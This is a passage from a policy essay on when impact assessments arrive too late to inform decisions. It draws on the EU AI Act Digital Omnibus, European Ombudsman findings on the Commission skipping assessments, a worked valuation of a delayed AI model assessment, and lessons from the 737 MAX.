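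Parliament and the ministers have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments, but only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. They passed the rules for general-purpose models without a new impact assessment. A study now would be too late for the 2024 vote, but it could still influence how the Commission enforces the rules. As adopted, the Act also requires the Commission to report by August 2029 on how it is working, which gives officials a later decision that the study would be in time to inform.

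When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, it published a staff document with its evidence instead of a full impact assessment. The main change was to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators had to approve the delay before the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and according to National Law Review it took effect only six days before that date.

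The staff document was on time, because legislators could read it before they voted. A full assessment might have come too late, since the public consultation alone would have taken 12 weeks of the eight and a half months available. But the approaching deadline limited what any analysis could change. By then, legislators mainly had to choose how long to postpone the duties, and nobody had to explain setting aside a particular finding.

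Other urgent proposals did worse. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) covers three non-AI cases, on farm policy, migrant smuggling and companies' sustainability duties. In all three, the Commission skipped the impact assessment because it considered the matter urgent.

The farm case is the clearest example of a late analysis. The Commission proposed looser environmental conditions for farmers on 15 March 2024, and the law passed on 13 May. The Commission published the document setting out its evidence more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after the law. Even if it had met its own three-month deadline, the document would have come about a month after the law. The Ombudsman found it difficult to see what purpose such a document could serve.

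In the migration case, the Commission published its two documents 4.5 and 5.5 months after the proposals, missing the three-month deadline. Legislators had still not passed the laws by November 2025, so they had plenty of time to use the evidence. Parliament also commissioned substitute impact assessments. A legislature that is willing to wait can therefore get an analysis even if the government has not produced one.

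The Ombudsman also found that the Commission kept poor records of why it skipped the assessments and who approved this. In the farm case, the Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations. It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. The Ombudsman noted that the Commission interpreted urgency so broadly that almost anything could qualify.

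The Commission answered that its rules on impact assessment are not legally binding and expressly allow exceptions. It considered the existing evidence sufficient, including assessments of the earlier laws it wanted to change. In the farm case, some protests had turned violent, and it feared they would escalate. It also argued that legislators had confirmed the urgency by passing the proposal within two months without substantial changes.

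The protests were a real reason to act quickly. The fast vote is a weaker argument, because legislators who had not seen an analysis were less able to suggest changes. The older assessments also could not fully replace a new one. If circumstances had changed enough that the laws needed urgent amendment, the Commission had to show which earlier findings still held.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions and set out what the replacement documents must contain. It kept the three-month deadline. The European Ombudsman welcomed the reply in her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), but doubted that three months would be early enough for laws that pass quickly. A better deadline would be a fixed number of days before the first vote, because legislators need the evidence by then, whenever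 the Commission made its proposal.

### Other ways to be late with AI

An AI assessment can meet its deadline and still be too late, because the world may change while evaluators work. Even if the ministry receives a perfect assessment in month 8 of its twelve-month rule, the assessment's value depends on what has happened by then.

| What has happened by month 8 | Value of the assessment |
|---|---|
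| Nothing relevant | $228m |
| Customers have moved away, so lifting the rule would restore only half the lost benefits | $114m |
| The company is about to release a successor, so the old model will matter for only one more month | $57m |
| Someone has published the weights, so the restriction no longer stops any harm | Nothing |

Once the model's weights are published, the restriction may stop no harm, in which case the ministry should lift it without waiting for the assessment. But it may still stop some harm, for instance because few people can afford to run the model themselves. If it stops a fifth of the harm, the break-even probability rises from 3% to 15%. Before publication, p = 5% was above break-even, so the ministry should have kept the rule until the better test cleared the model. Now p is below break-even, so the ministry should lift the rule and restore it only if the test raises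 an alarm, which would put p at 30%.

If a company replaces a model just as evaluators finish assessing it, their work can still help, provided they kept the tasks and can run them on the successor within days.

By the time an assessment is finished, a company may have dismissed the team that built the restricted product or moved its research abroad. Its customers may have rebuilt their software around a competitor's model. Lifting the rule does not reverse these changes, and companies that expect a long restriction may make them early. An assessor could ask the company in the first week which of its losses will become permanent and when. If a major customer must choose a new supplier by day 40, a preliminary result on day 35 may be more useful than a better one on day 90.

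Officials can guard against all these problems by writing down a *last useful date*, the day after which no result could change the decision. They should move it earlier if someone leaks the model's weights or the company announces a successor. Evaluators can then drop tests that would finish too late and answer the most important question first.

### What late analysis can still do

When an assessment comes too late for one rule, officials can use it to write the next one. In December 2020, after the House committee finished investigating the 737 MAX, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems. The law came too late to prevent the two crashes, but it applied to aircraft the FAA had yet to certify.

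Evaluators can also use late results to measure how good their tests are. If they record each prediction and later compare it with what happened, they can estimate how often they clear dangerous models and how often they raise false alarms about safe ones. They need many cases to do this, because if one model in 20 is dangerous, a record of 20 models would on average contain only one dangerous model. That is far too few to tell whether a test catches 80% of dangerous models or 60%. Governments would learn faster if they shared their results.

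Another use is compensation. After investigators found that two Boeing pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the company agreed in 2021 to pay $500m into a fund for the victims' families and to compensate its airline customers. A government could likewise compensate a company for a restriction that lasted too long. If the ministry promised a result by month 2 and delivered it in month 8, the delay would have forfeited $360m of benefits from a safe model.

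It would be better for a government to pay the company for each month that the assessment is overdue, whatever the result and up to a fixed limit, than to pay only if the model turns out to be safe. Paying only for safe models would give officials a reason to find models dangerous, while paying for overdue months would give them a financial reason to finish on time. If the monthly payment were also fixed, companies would gain nothing by exaggerating their losses. A company should lose the payment for any delay it caused, for example by refusing evaluators access.

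Late analysis can also help the public hold officials accountable, but the public should judge them by what they could have known when they decided. Recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique dangers, yet Walters still considers the early caution prudent, because scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm. NIH deserves more criticism for leaving the rules unchanged after the evidence improved. On 3 December 2018, the FAA had a forecast of further crashes, so investigators can fairly ask why nobody tested its assumptions before the second aircraft crashed. They can judge what officials could have known only if officials keep dated records of what they knew and why they acted.
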